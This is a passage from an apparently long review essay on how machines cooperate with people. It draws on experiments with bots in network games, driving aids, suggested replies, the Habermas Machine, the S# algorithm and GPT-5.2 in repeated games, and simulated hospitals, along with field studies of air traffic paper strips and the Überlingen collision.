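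In a second experiment, a single bot with five ties used a more flexible rule. If a neighbour had kept the money, the bot left and connected to someone who had paid. If a neighbour had paid but was connected to someone who hadn't, the bot offered to cut that tie. If all of a neighbour's connections had paid, the bot offered to introduce the neighbour to another cooperative player. Cooperation improved, even though the bot eventually made introductions more than half the time. Introductions were no longer harmful once cooperative players had found each other. This bot had slightly more cooperative know-how than the other bots because it adjusted its help to the situation around each person, but it didn't need a model of anyone's intentions.

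The tie-cutting still worked when people were told about the bots. But the players were anonymous strangers who could drop each other without social consequences, while an air traffic controller can't disconnect from a colleague who is slow to help. Shirado and Christakis describe the tie-cutting method as a form of ostracism and warn that tightly connected groups might be prone to groupthink.

### Driving aids and taking turns

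The bots left it to the people to change colour or accept a tie. A machine can also take over the decisions in which people cooperate, and then they may stop cooperating. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested this with 150 pairs of people. Each person used an onboard camera to drive a small robotic car remotely along a single-lane road, towards their partner's car. A driver could leave the road to let the other pass, but this cut the car's speed by 75 per cent. Each pair played ten rounds, and each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly.

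This is the game of Chicken again, but the drivers play it repeatedly, so they can play fairly by taking turns leaving the road. Suppose a driver earns 10 points for a clear run and loses 4 for leaving the road. If both drivers always leave the road, each earns 6 per round. If they take turns, each alternates between 10 and 6, averaging 8. If neither leaves the road, they crash and earn nothing.

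The researchers gave some pairs autobraking, which stopped each car once at a fixed distance from the other and left the drivers to decide who would give way. Other pairs had autosteering, which swerved the cars off the road at the last moment. A third set had both devices, and a fourth drove without assistance. Half the pairs could send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The percentage of rounds in which drivers were taking turns was as follows:

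| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Both devices | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Autosteering changes the payoffs. If the automatic swerve lowers a driver's payoff by 3 in the example, two drivers who both keep going earn 7 each. Each driver then does better by keeping going than by leaving the road, whatever the other does, so both keep going and earn 7, when they could have earned 8 by taking turns.

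Payoffs don't fully explain why drivers failed to take turns, however. When the cars had both devices, taking turns was still the most profitable approach because the automatic manoeuvre cost more than swerving by hand. Yet drivers rarely did it, even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that once a machine prevents the collision, people may stop seeing the road as a shared problem. Speed probably matters too, since drivers with autosteering approached each other faster, which left little time to notice that the other driver had moved aside early.

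Autosteering reduced the give-and-take between drivers, but while it was on, collisions fell and average earnings among pairs with messages rose from about 56 cents a round to 65. Drivers with autosteering also earned more than unassisted pairs who took turns. Autobraking made people more willing to give way, but it delayed their arrival and did not significantly reduce crashes. A designer who cared only about joint performance in this game would therefore choose autosteering, even though it made people less cooperative.

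Fifteen pairs drove with autosteering for five rounds and then without it for five. After losing the device, they did not give way significantly more often than researchers would have expected if it had stayed on. Pairs who gained autosteering halfway through adapted to it quickly. Five rounds are too few to tell whether drivers who lost it would eventually start giving way more often, but the result is a reason for caution about any machine that people sometimes have to work without.

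The machine's lack of cooperative ability doesn't explain this, because neither device had a model of the drivers, and autosteering did more than autobraking to manage the interference between drivers. Shirado and colleagues think the important difference is that autobraking supports a person's decision, while autosteering replaces it. That is plausible, but autobraking also slowed the cars and gave people more time to coordinate, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

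*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared real robotic cars with virtual ones in an experiment with 120 pairs. When drivers had autosteering, no pair took turns in either setting. One participant who had it wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver", while an unassisted driver wrote, "We took turns staying on the road." The results for real cars closely match those of the 2023 study, and the same researcher led both studies, so most of the new evidence probably comes from the virtual cars. With virtual cars, unassisted drivers took turns in 15 per cent of rounds without messages and 17 per cent with them.

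A crash in these experiments cost a driver at most $1.50 and could not injure anyone, so using virtual cars did not make the stakes more realistic. People who could be injured might give way much earlier instead of waiting to see whether the machine would swerve.

### Replies that a machine suggests

Someone writing with a machine's help is in a similar position to a driver with a steering aid. In a talk on what he calls "hybrid actors", Shirado (2025) lists the driving study alongside newer experiments on AI-assisted speakers and on suggested messages between groups.

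The most familiar machines of this type suggest short replies to messages such as emails. They use large collections of text to predict what a person might type, and the person can pick a suggestion or ignore them all. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023) reports that such replies already made up 12 per cent of messages sent through Gmail in 2017. The program can make these suggestions without a goal in the conversation or any representation of the two people's relationship.

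Such suggestions can nevertheless help. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and well-being, describes experiments in which pairs of people texted each other. Suggested replies made the exchanges faster and, under some conditions, made people feel closer and see each other as more cooperative. Negative suggestions made the conversation more negative, even when the researchers measured only the words people wrote themselves. As with the bots that offered ties, much of the effect depends on what the designer decides to offer.

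According to the review, using AI tended to improve the tone, but people who thought their partner was using it sometimes rated that partner more negatively. This association does not prove that suspicion lowers the ratings, because people who write coldly may be more likely to arouse suspicion. But in studies that ask people to judge messages they believe involve AI, they often see less effort and authenticity, particularly in emotional messages, and trust the sender less. Those messages are mostly hypothetical, so the studies may exaggerate how people react in a real conversation.

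The players in the colouring game had less reason to mind, since a neighbour's choice of colour doesn't express affection. A message of condolence, however, is valuable partly because the sender took the trouble to write it. A machine that helps people communicate only while its help goes unnoticed seems a poor basis for lasting trust. But the review also describes an experiment in which people blamed the AI when a conversation went badly, which may sometimes spare the other person blame.

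### A mediator that predicts agreement

The machine in Tessler and colleagues' *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) also works on language, but its task is harder. Participants give their opinions on a social or political question. The machine then drafts a statement for the whole group and revises it after participants criticise it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. This did not happen when people only shared their opinions with each other, which suggests that reading other people's views was not enough to produce the change.

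This machine seems to have know-how-to-cooperate. Tessler and colleagues call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and designed it to maximise the group's approval. Its training included reward modelling, in which a model learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate new text. The machine can therefore predict what people will endorse and use their criticisms to improve its draft. If disagreement about the wording is a form of interference, the machine's whole function is to manage it.

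The mediator is still not a partner in Klein and colleagues' sense, because it has no opinion of its own to defend and makes no commitment to the group. Lacking these probably makes it more useful as a mediator, and does not mean it has no cooperative ability. The noisy bots and the fixed colours are much better evidence that a machine can help people without a model of them, but the mediator is evidence that such a model can be useful for finding words that several people will accept.

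Approval is also easier to measure than cooperation. A machine trained to please everyone could write something vague, although the ratings for clarity and informativeness are evidence against this. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. People who draft a statement together may learn how to handle their next disagreement. They lose that chance, among other things, if a machine does the drafting.

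The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models perform deliberative tasks. Endorsing a statement in an experiment commits a person to very little. A residents' association that has to share the cost of a new roof would be a more demanding test, especially if its members had to settle the next dispute without the machine.

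## Experiments that vary how well the machine cooperates

When the machine is one of the partners, the direct way to test how much its cooperative ability matters is to change that ability, keep everything else the same and see how well the pair does. It is hard to change only that ability, because letting the machine talk usually means letting the person talk back, and a machine designed to be helpful may help in several ways. The clearest attempts come from repeated two-player games and a simulated pair of hospitals.

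### An algorithm with and without messages

In a repeated game, each player can reward or punish what the other did in earlier rounds. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall et al., 2018) compared 25 algorithms by having them play one another in many repeated games with two players and two choices. Algorithms based on minimising regret, the central method of the champion poker programs, did poorly. Great skill at beating an opponent evidently does not make a program good at cooperating with a partner. Only S++ did well on all six of the study's measures, whether the game lasted 100 rounds or 50,000.

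S++ uses the rules of the game to compute a set of strategies, which Crandall and colleagues call experts. Some experts stick to a particular compromise, while others offer a compromise and punish a partner who departs from it. S++ also keeps an aspiration level, which is an estimate of the average payoff it can earn. It rules out the experts that could not reach that level, picks one of the rest and follows it for several rounds. Then it adjusts the aspiration level based on what it earned and chooses again.

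In an example Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. One expert offers cooperation and, if the partner defects, punishes until the partner has earned less than she would have from steady cooperation. A partner who defects and keeps defecting has 5 + 1 = 6 after one round of punishment, the same as she would have earned from two rounds of cooperation. After a second round of punishment she has 7, when three rounds of cooperation would have earned her 9, so the expert goes back to offering cooperation.

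This shows some know-how-to-cooperate, since the program deals with a conflict and then restores cooperation. It worked when S++ played a copy of itself. But when S++ played people in four games of at least 50 rounds each, the pairs reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People didn't consistently cooperate with each other in these games either, so the lack of communication may have been part of the problem. A person whose partner defects twice in a row can't tell whether the partner is punishing her, has given up on her or is choosing at random.

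Crandall and colleagues then extended the algorithm to send messages. At the start of each round, the new version, S#, sends messages from a fixed list that describe what the current expert is doing. For the expert in the example, the messages would propose cooperation and threaten to punish any departure from it. Later messages would praise a partner who complied and complain about one who didn't, announce the punishment, gloat while it lasted and declare forgiveness at the end. If the partner proposes a plan, S# looks for an expert that fits the plan and could still meet its aspiration level. It gives less weight to proposals from partners who don't do what they propose, and stops sending messages to those who keep ignoring its own proposals.

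In the last of three studies with people, 66 volunteers played three games through a screen that hid whether their partner was a person. The pairs compared as follows:

| Pair | Mutual cooperation without messages | Mutual cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | infrequent | about twice as much |
| A person and S# | infrequent | about twice as much |
| Two copies of S# | about as much as people reached with messages | the most of any pair |

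The second row shows the effect of letting both the person and the machine send messages, so it doesn't isolate the value of the machine's ability to communicate. Two people gained about as much from messages as a person and S# did. Isolating the machine's contribution would require testing people with a machine that they can talk to but that can't answer, or with one that talks to them without listening.

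An early version of S# could send messages but ignored every reply. It played a game in which two players, either two people or a person and a machine, take turns choosing from nine blocks until each has three. The players do best by alternating who collects the most valuable set each round. This plan was too complicated to express with a fixed list of phrases, so the machine sent general proposals such as "Let's cooperate" and relied on its partner to infer the rest. Sending messages still substantially increased its earnings with people in this game, although ignoring the replies hurt its performance.

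S# sent significantly more threats and hateful messages than people did, while people sent more praise. Even so, participants did not rate S# significantly differently from people on intelligence, clarity of intentions or usefulness of messages. S# usually did what it had said it would do, because its messages came from the strategy it was following.

Earnings in this study correlated closely with mutual cooperation (about 0.91), so cooperation is a reasonable proxy for performance here. It would have been a poor proxy in Shirado and colleagues' driving game, where autosteering stopped drivers from taking turns but increased their earnings.

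Oudah (2018), in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, combined several ways of playing with several ways of talking and tested the resulting algorithms on people in four games. The results are useful to someone building a machine to win people over, because they suggest which properties are sufficient. They don't show that a machine must know how to cooperate, since one without those properties might win people over in some other way, for example if someone has told them how it behaves.

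### One conversation with a language model

S# could choose only from a list of phrases, but in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people talked freely with a language model, GPT-5.2, while they played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of the 234 participants played against another person instead. Each participant played seven games. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Each player earned 30 points in a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing.

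With these payoffs, cooperation is a good bet even for a doubtful player. Suppose she is choosing between two plans. She can defect throughout, or she can play Tit-for-Tat, which means starting with cooperation and then copying whatever her partner did in the previous round. Her average earnings per game depend on what her partner does:

| | Partner plays Tit-for-Tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
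| She plays Tit-for-Tat | 150 | 68 |
| She always defects | 105 | 85 |

Tit-for-Tat earns her 45 more points against the first partner and 17 fewer against the second. It is the better plan if she thinks the chance of meeting the first is more than 17/62, or about 27 per cent.

GPT-5.2 was very much a partner of the first kind. It opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten whether or not the participant could talk to it. It rarely defected first, and Tit-for-Tat described its play better than any other strategy. People who knew this should nearly all have cooperated. What they did depended heavily on whether they had talked to it:

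| Partner | Communication | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Chat before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Chat before every round | about 77% |

The machine was willing to cooperate in all three conditions, so the rise from 49 to 84 per cent must come mostly from people's beliefs about it, or from what they had promised it. The effect appeared in the first round of each game, before either player had moved, and didn't fade over the seven games. The silent participants apparently didn't learn from watching the machine play what the others learned from one conversation. One reason may be that a person who defects in every round will see a Tit-for-Tat partner cooperate once and then defect for the rest of the game, which looks like bad faith unless the person knows they caused it.

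The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 needed to be able to hold a conversation for this to happen. Participants may have needed only to know how it played, which a printed notice could have told them, serving the same purpose as the painted line in the hospital corridor. Anwar and Georgalos did not include a condition with such a notice. But participants also used the conversation to promise to cooperate, and they almost always kept those promises. They wrote more to the machine than to other people about payoffs and whether promises were credible. A notice can't accept a promise or respond to a doubt, so if those exchanges changed people's behaviour, the machine's ability to talk contributed to the result.

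More frequent conversation hardly increased cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos modelled their experiment on one by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which two people who could chat before every round cooperated more than two who could chat only before each game. Anwar and Georgalos think GPT-5.2 was so predictable that there were no problems for further conversation to fix. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in what the players could see. GPT-5.2's partners always saw its real move, whereas Dvorak and Fehrler's players received a signal of their partner's move that was wrong one time in ten. Those players had much more to sort out because they sometimes saw a defection that never happened.

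The same difference matters for judging GPT-5.2 as a partner. After someone defected against it, it punished them for longer than people did. This did little harm in an experiment where most people cooperated and every move was visible. But if the machine sometimes misread a move, or a person pressed the wrong key, one mistake could lead to many rounds of mutual defection, and talking before every round might then be worthwhile.

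Psychologists have often found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a tendency some call the machine penalty. Anwar and Georgalos found no sign of it among participants who could talk. Cooperation was about 8 percentage points higher with the machine than with another person, but this difference was on the edge of statistical significance and was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games. Since nobody played another person in silence, we can't tell whether a penalty would have appeared without conversation.

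How people cooperated with the machine also gives some reason to worry. When they could chat before every round, the most common strategy against another person was Tit-for-Tat, used by 40 per cent of participants. Nobody seemed to use it against GPT-5.2. The most common strategy against GPT-5.2 was to cooperate whatever happened, used by 40 per cent, compared with 15 per cent against a person. So few games went wrong that the estimates can't cleanly separate people who would always cooperate from people who had no occasion to stop. If many would always cooperate, they were safe only because GPT-5.2 did not take advantage of them. A machine that talked just as agreeably about cooperation and then defected would be a much harder test.

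### Two hospitals that share staff

Two-move games leave out much of what makes shared work difficult, such as noticing that the other party is busy. *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016) varied how cooperative a machine was in a task that includes this difficulty. The participant ran one simulated hospital and an automated agent ran its neighbour. Each started with three nurses, two doctors and two surgeons, and the participant had six rooms to fill. Each patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon for 60 seconds, so the participant could use all six rooms only by borrowing all three of the neighbour's nurses. Each waiting room held six patients, and the hospital turned away any others.

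Each trial lasted eight minutes and included a busy period and a quiet one. The agent's hospital was quiet when the participant's was busy, and vice versa. The obvious way to do well was to lend staff during the quiet period and borrow them during the busy one. Chiou told participants only to treat as many patients as possible, so they had to discover this strategy themselves.

The participants worked with two versions of the agent. One was more willing to lend staff than the other, and the willingness of both depended on how many patients they had waiting:

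| Patients waiting at the agent's hospital | High-cooperation agent agrees to lend | Low-cooperation agent agrees to lend |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100% of the time | 50% of the time |
| 3–4 | 75% | 25% |
| 5–6 | 50% | never |

The high-cooperation agent also checked whether the participant had a suitable person free before asking for staff, while the low-cooperation agent asked whenever it needed someone. This difference mattered because a request covered the participant's controls until she answered it.

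Checking before asking manages interference, and lending a nurse makes the other hospital's work easier, so Chiou's two agents differ in both parts of know-how-to-cooperate. A difference in results can't show which part was responsible. Neither agent models what the participant believes or intends. The high-cooperation agent relies only on a count of its own patients and a check of who is free at the other hospital.

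Chiou ran the experiment twice, with 36 people each time. The participant's quiet period came before her busy one in the first experiment and after it in the second. Both times, the two hospitals together treated significantly more patients with the high-cooperation agent, though the difference was small. Staff whom one hospital didn't use often treated patients in the other, so the agent's hospital gained much of what the participant's hospital lost when the agent was less generous. In the first experiment, the low-cooperation agent treated more patients in its own hospital than the high-cooperation agent did, so a manager who judged each agent by its own patients would have chosen the one that was worse for the two hospitals together.

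People also adapted to the agent they had. In the first experiment, they agreed to about 36 per cent of the high-cooperation agent's requests but only 23 per cent of the low-cooperation agent's. Chiou counted only requests that the participant could have granted, so the gap isn't due to the low-cooperation agent asking for people who weren't there. It might be due to that agent's frequent interruptions, if participants grew tired of them.

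Participants asked the low-cooperation agent for staff more often than they asked the other agent, perhaps because they were trying again after a refusal. With three patients waiting, the low-cooperation agent refuses three requests in four, so a participant would need four attempts on average to borrow a nurse, compared with between one and two for the other agent. Each attempt takes a few clicks that the participant could have spent on her own patients.

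Reciprocity does not explain why the agent's generosity helped. In the first experiment, participants gave the high-cooperation agent about 19 per cent fewer staff than they received from it, and gave the low-cooperation agent about 10 per cent more than they received. Participant and agent together still did better when the agent was highly cooperative. A nurse treats more patients in a hospital with a queue than in one without, and participants finished these trials in their busy period. Returning as many staff as they received would have sent staff away when they were most useful.

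In the second experiment, the participants' busy period came before the agent's. Participants concentrated on their own rooms and put off asking for help. Their requests peaked near the end of their busy period, when patients had already piled up, so they were still using staff the agent needed for its own. Yet they remained willing to help when the agent asked them for a staff member. Chiou concludes that cooperation may have two dimensions, responding to others and taking the initiative, and that pressure mainly affected initiative.

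This suggests giving overloaded people help without making them ask for it. In the second part of the research, Chiou changed the rules so that each hospital gave staff to the other without a request, and tried this with two groups of 25 people. The hospitals exchanged more staff than under the old rules, and the pairs' joint scores were higher. People also gave staff to the high-cooperation agent at better times than to the low-cooperation one. The evidence for the gain from the new rules is weaker than the evidence for differences between the agents, because it comes from comparing separate experiments with different participants. The gain fits what Millot and Lemoine said about organisation, since a designer chose the rules of exchange before anyone started work. The new rules still require cooperative ability, because an agent that gives staff away unasked needs some way to decide when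 to do it.

Chiou compares an agent that cooperates a little with one that cooperates more, but doesn't test one that never cooperates. Even the low-cooperation agent lends staff and returns some of what it borrows. The pattern of demand also favored cooperation, because one hospital always had spare capacity when the other was short. If both had been busy at once, lending a nurse would have helped one hospital at the other's expense, and the more cooperative agent might have had no advantage.

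The usefulness of a cooperative agent might also be hard to notice outside a laboratory. Chiou warns that organisations may neglect cooperation because it may not improve results in routine conditions, even if it helps a system cope with a surge. A hospital that tried both agents in a quiet week could reasonably conclude that they were equally good.

### How much depends on the person

In all three sets of experiments, the person caused some of what went wrong. Crandall and colleagues attribute the better results of pairs of S# compared with pairs of people to two human habits. Many people abandoned cooperation after it was going well, which almost always left them worse off, and a sizable number broke their word. They estimate that if the people had been as loyal and honest as S#, two people would have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of the program. The estimate assumes that nothing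 else about how people played would have changed. A more loyal player might well have changed how her partner played, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

The pattern was similar with GPT-5.2. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. People kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected despite their threat to punish it, they carried out the threat only about half the time. This leniency is less clearly a failing, because letting a single defection go can save a partnership. GPT-5.2 might have been a better partner if it had done so more readily. But the same leniency would hurt people dealing with a machine that defected whenever it could get away with it.

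Participants often didn't use ordinary cooperative skills, even when doing so would have benefited them. These skills were keeping their word, not spoiling an arrangement that worked, and asking for help before the queue was full. Nothing in the machine prevented participants from using them. The results therefore give weaker support than they first seem to for the view that the machine needn't cooperate because people can. A designer who relies on users to cooperate has to plan for what they actually do, and in the hospital task they did worst when they most needed help.

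The machine's behaviour also affected how cooperative people were. People lent more to the agent that lent more, and cooperated far more with GPT-5.2 once it had spoken to them. The person's skill and the machine's therefore can't simply be added together, because someone who seems a poor partner to a silent machine may cooperate well with one that states its plan.

Training could narrow the gap in some jobs. The air traffic controllers in the French experiments were trained professionals, whereas Chiou's participants were not recruited for experience running hospitals and had only two practice trials of two minutes each. None of this shows whether some people are consistently better than others at working with machines. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's cooperative skill, then pair the same people with several machines and see whether those who did well with one did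 well with the rest.

### Levels of cooperation

If cooperative ability comes in degrees, the most informative experiment would test the machine at several of them on the same task. In *Towards Levels of Cooperation*, Pacaux-Lemoine and Vanderhaegen (2013) provided a way to define these degrees. They start from the division between know-how and know-how-to-cooperate and treat each level of cooperation as a particular combination of the parts. This scale differs in kind from Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation.

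Pacaux-Lemoine and Vanderhaegen also point out that every agent weighs what it might gain from cooperating against what it might lose. They propose to assess each level of cooperation by its benefits, costs and deficits. In Chiou's hospitals, for example, a hospital that lends a nurse for a minute loses nothing if she would have been idle, but otherwise loses up to one patient's treatment. The neighboring hospital can treat one more patient if it has a free room and doctor. A higher level of cooperation is worth having only if the agent can distinguish these cases often enough, which was the purpose of the check before each request.

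Later work applies the idea to robots in dangerous places. *Applying a Systematic Approach to Design Human-Robot Cooperation in Dynamic Environments* (Tula, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid to identify what each member of a team, in this case one person and two robots, can do in the task and in cooperating with the others, and then to allocate tasks as conditions change. The grid might show, for example, that both robots can cross rubble but only the person can decide whether a noise behind a wall is worth investigating. It would also show whether any member of the team can relay the noise to the person and the decision back to a robot.

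In *Agent's Cooperation Levels to Enhance Human-Robot Teaming* (2024), Tula and colleagues added an "intelligent assistant system" to a team of this size and designed four levels of cooperation for it. The robots themselves may then need less cooperative ability, because the assistant can supply some of it. People who debate whether "the machine" must know how to cooperate tend to overlook this possibility, since they assume there is only one machine.

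*Cooperation*, a fuller account of the work, emphasises that the assistant can improve cooperation and make the task more efficient. It presents the four levels as a proof of concept, which is good evidence that engineers can build them but much weaker evidence of how much each one helps. Measuring that would require a number of teams to work at all four levels in varying order, on missions of similar difficulty. It would be especially useful to know whether the step from the lowest level to the next brings most of the gain. The results for the machine that talked without listening and the agent that checked before asking both suggest that the first small additions can be valuable, but they come from different tasks and don't show how much a further step would have added.

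Combining many experiments could in principle help, but only if they measured the same thing. Anwar and Georgalos cite a meta-analysis of 163 studies by Qin and colleagues, which found that people favour an AI over a human only when they think the AI is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they are averse to it. The preference for AI is also weaker in studies that measure what people do than in studies that measure their attitudes. The meta-analysis helps predict whether people will accept a machine, but it doesn't measure how well they perform with it, and it doesn't separate the machine's know-how from its know-how-to-cooperate.

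## Machines in service: field studies, accidents and the rules that followed

Air traffic controllers have long cooperated using paper strips, which have no abilities of their own. A printer produces a strip for each flight some minutes before the aircraft reaches the sector. Each strip shows the aircraft's identity, speed, route and altitude, and the controllers keep the strips in columns on a board next to the radar screen. In *Is Paper Safer?*, Mackay describes four months with a team of controllers near Paris, followed by visits to seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands.

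The radar picture updates automatically as the aircraft move, but the strips change only when a controller writes on them or moves them. The strips therefore show what the controllers have decided and what they still have to do.

### How controllers use a strip of paper

When the radar controller tells a pilot to descend to 25,000 feet, he writes the new level on the flight's strip with a downward arrow, and underlines it when the pilot agrees. The planning controller beside him can see the decision without asking. If two aircraft worry him, he puts their strips next to each other or slides them partly out of the column, which she can also see.

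A planning controller can also use the paper strips to manage her colleague's attention. Mackay noticed that one controller kept a new strip out of her colleague's sight if he didn't need it yet, moved it to the edge of his view if he would need it soon, and put it on top of his board if it was urgent. He could still finish what he was doing first. Klein and colleagues wanted a machine teammate to judge when to interrupt like this. Here the planning controller makes that judgement, and the strips let her act on it without speaking.

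The strips help controllers check each other's work because they carry some of the same information as the radar. *Human communication, mutual awareness and system dependability* (Rognin and Blanquart, 2001) describes this at the Shannon control centre in Ireland. The planning controller reads on a strip when an aircraft should reach a certain point, while the radar controller works it out from the aircraft's position and speed. The planning controller also hears what the radar controller tells the pilots. If he clears an aircraft to a level that another strip shows as occupied, she can tell him or speak to the pilot herself.

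In the control rooms near Paris, whoever picks up a strip becomes responsible for that aircraft, and everyone can see who has the strip. When a sector gets too busy, the controllers split it and carry some of the strips to another desk. Mackay found that a relief controller rarely needed more than a minute with the strips and the radar before directing traffic. The previous controller stayed nearby for about five minutes in case of trouble.

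In these examples, only the controllers have know-how-to-cooperate. This is good evidence that people can cooperate through a medium, but a strip has no goals and takes no action, so it never interferes with anyone. A machine that acts can interfere, even if it does very little. The centre at Maastricht had an electronic display of strips, which the controllers ignored almost completely because, they said, the strips arranged themselves automatically, "making them useless". A controller who arranges the strips herself remembers the traffic better, and a colleague can tell from the arrangement what she is planning. The software's tidy display provided neither benefit. But Maastricht also had much simpler traffic than Paris, so its controllers may have needed strips less anyway.

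One fault of paper strips is that they can get lost. A student controller once put a strip in his pocket when he was busy and then forgot where it was. In a control tower where controllers sometimes threw strips to each other, one fell on the floor and the receiving controller didn't notice at first. The aircraft still appeared on the radar, so controllers could lose a strip without forgetting the aircraft.

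The controllers were attached to their strips but may not have needed them. *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?*, by Durso, Batsakes and colleagues, draws on about 220 hours of observations at five American centres. Controllers there believed that marking strips helped them remember and communicate. But when Albright, Truitt and colleagues took the strips away from 20 controllers in an Atlanta simulator, neither performance nor perceived workload changed (*How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips*, 1996). The controllers called up flight plans on a screen more often and spent more time looking at the radar. The only clear drawback was that they took longer to grant pilots' requests.

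Albright and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which instructors could read a simplified strip but not write on it or move it. These instructors granted more requests, and granted them sooner, than those who used strips normally. For one person's own work, the information on a strip may therefore matter more than marking it. But the Atlanta experiment assessed controllers individually, in 25-minute scenarios, so it could hardly have measured how much a strip helps a colleague who has to catch a mistake or take over.

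NATS's *Replacing paper strips with digital* (2017) describes the introduction of an electronic system in the London terminal control room. By 2020, when Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger published *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems*, electronic strips had replaced paper in Europe's lower-airspace centres. Controllers could record their decisions faster, and they still picked up unspoken cues from the radio and combined them with what they saw on several displays. They could evidently work without paper, at least once they had a usable replacement.

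Rognin and Blanquart warn that controllers may go on believing they share the same picture after they have stopped doing so. Controllers learn much from each other by overhearing and glancing, and nobody confirms that they have noticed. A better display would not remove this weakness. In difficult conditions, controllers usually switch to telling each other things directly, but they first have to realise that conditions have become difficult. Rognin, Salembier and Zouinar (2000), in *Cooperation, reliability of socio-technical systems and allocation of function*, therefore recommend that anyone who gives a task to a machine should also assess how this affects cooperation among the people, since that cooperation is one of the main things that make such systems reliable.

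### Notes that need agreement

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, follows a fixed scoring rule. Users write notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate the notes. The software uses past ratings to estimate which users tend to disagree, then favours notes that those users all find helpful.

Suppose 150 raters lean one way and 50 lean the other. One note gets votes from 90 per cent of the larger group and 10 per cent of the smaller, or 140 in total. Another gets votes from 60 per cent of each group, or 120 in total. The first would win a simple vote, but the scoring rule ranks the second higher because its support doesn't depend on which side the raters are on.

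As with the bots that offered to cut ties between players, the designers supplied the cooperative know-how in advance, so the scoring rule does not need to negotiate with anyone or understand the note. However, a note cannot discourage sharing until it appears, and by the time opponents have agreed on one, a popular post may have reached most of its audience. On the most divisive subjects, they may never agree, and the post then stays uncorrected.

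### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 carrying cargo and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both aircraft had a working collision-avoidance device, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision almost second by second.

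The device, called TCAS, tracks nearby aircraft and first gives a spoken traffic warning. If the danger grows, it commands the pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, their devices coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent. Here the aircraft were approaching at right angles at 36,000 feet. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its TCAS commanded a descent.

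| Seconds before the collision | TCAS in the Boeing | TCAS in the Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | "Descend, descend" | "Climb, climb" | Finishes the instruction |
| 29 | | | Repeats it |
| 22 | "Increase descent" | | |
| 13 | | | Misses the Boeing crew's report that they are descending |
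| 8 | | "Increase climb" | Radar image first shows the Boeing's descent |

The Boeing's pilots began descending about two seconds after the command. In the Tupolev, the pilot was already pushing the nose down on the controller's instruction when the command to climb sounded. The copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, said, "It says climb." The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, which ended the discussion. When the device commanded a steeper climb, the copilot spoke up again, but nobody followed up.

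Either plan alone would probably have prevented the collision. European air traffic specialists simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS commands accurately. The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision and would have passed under the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

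The controller didn't know that his instruction contradicted TCAS. The system did not send its commands to the ground, so he could learn of them only if a pilot told him. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after the first one, as soon as the frequency was free. By then he had turned to another workstation to deal with a delayed Airbus landing at Friedrichshafen. His radar image refreshed only every 12 seconds, so he still thought the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, and told the Tupolev's crew so. He also told them it was to their right, when it was to their left.

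He had noticed the conflict late because several other safeguards had failed. Technicians were modifying the centre's systems that night, which disabled the visual alert that should have warned him two minutes ahead. An audible alert was still available, but it was designed to sound only when aircraft were within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. The main telephone lines had been out of use and the backup was faulty, so his seven attempts to call Friedrichshafen failed. Controllers in Karlsruhe called him three times in the 48 seconds before the collision. The main lines were working again by then, but nobody had told him, and he didn't answer.

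Even the paper strips were little help. They listed no point where the two routes crossed, and both aircraft had permission to fly more direct routes than the strips showed. Mackay had noted that such shortcuts save time but increase the risk of conflict. Someone comparing the strips with the radar could still have noticed the problem, and that was the planning controller's job. But at Zurich one of the two night controllers usually went to rest when traffic was light, leaving the other to do both jobs. Management had tolerated this for years. The methods that worked well near Paris and at Shannon depend on two controllers working side by side.

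### Why two working devices were not enough

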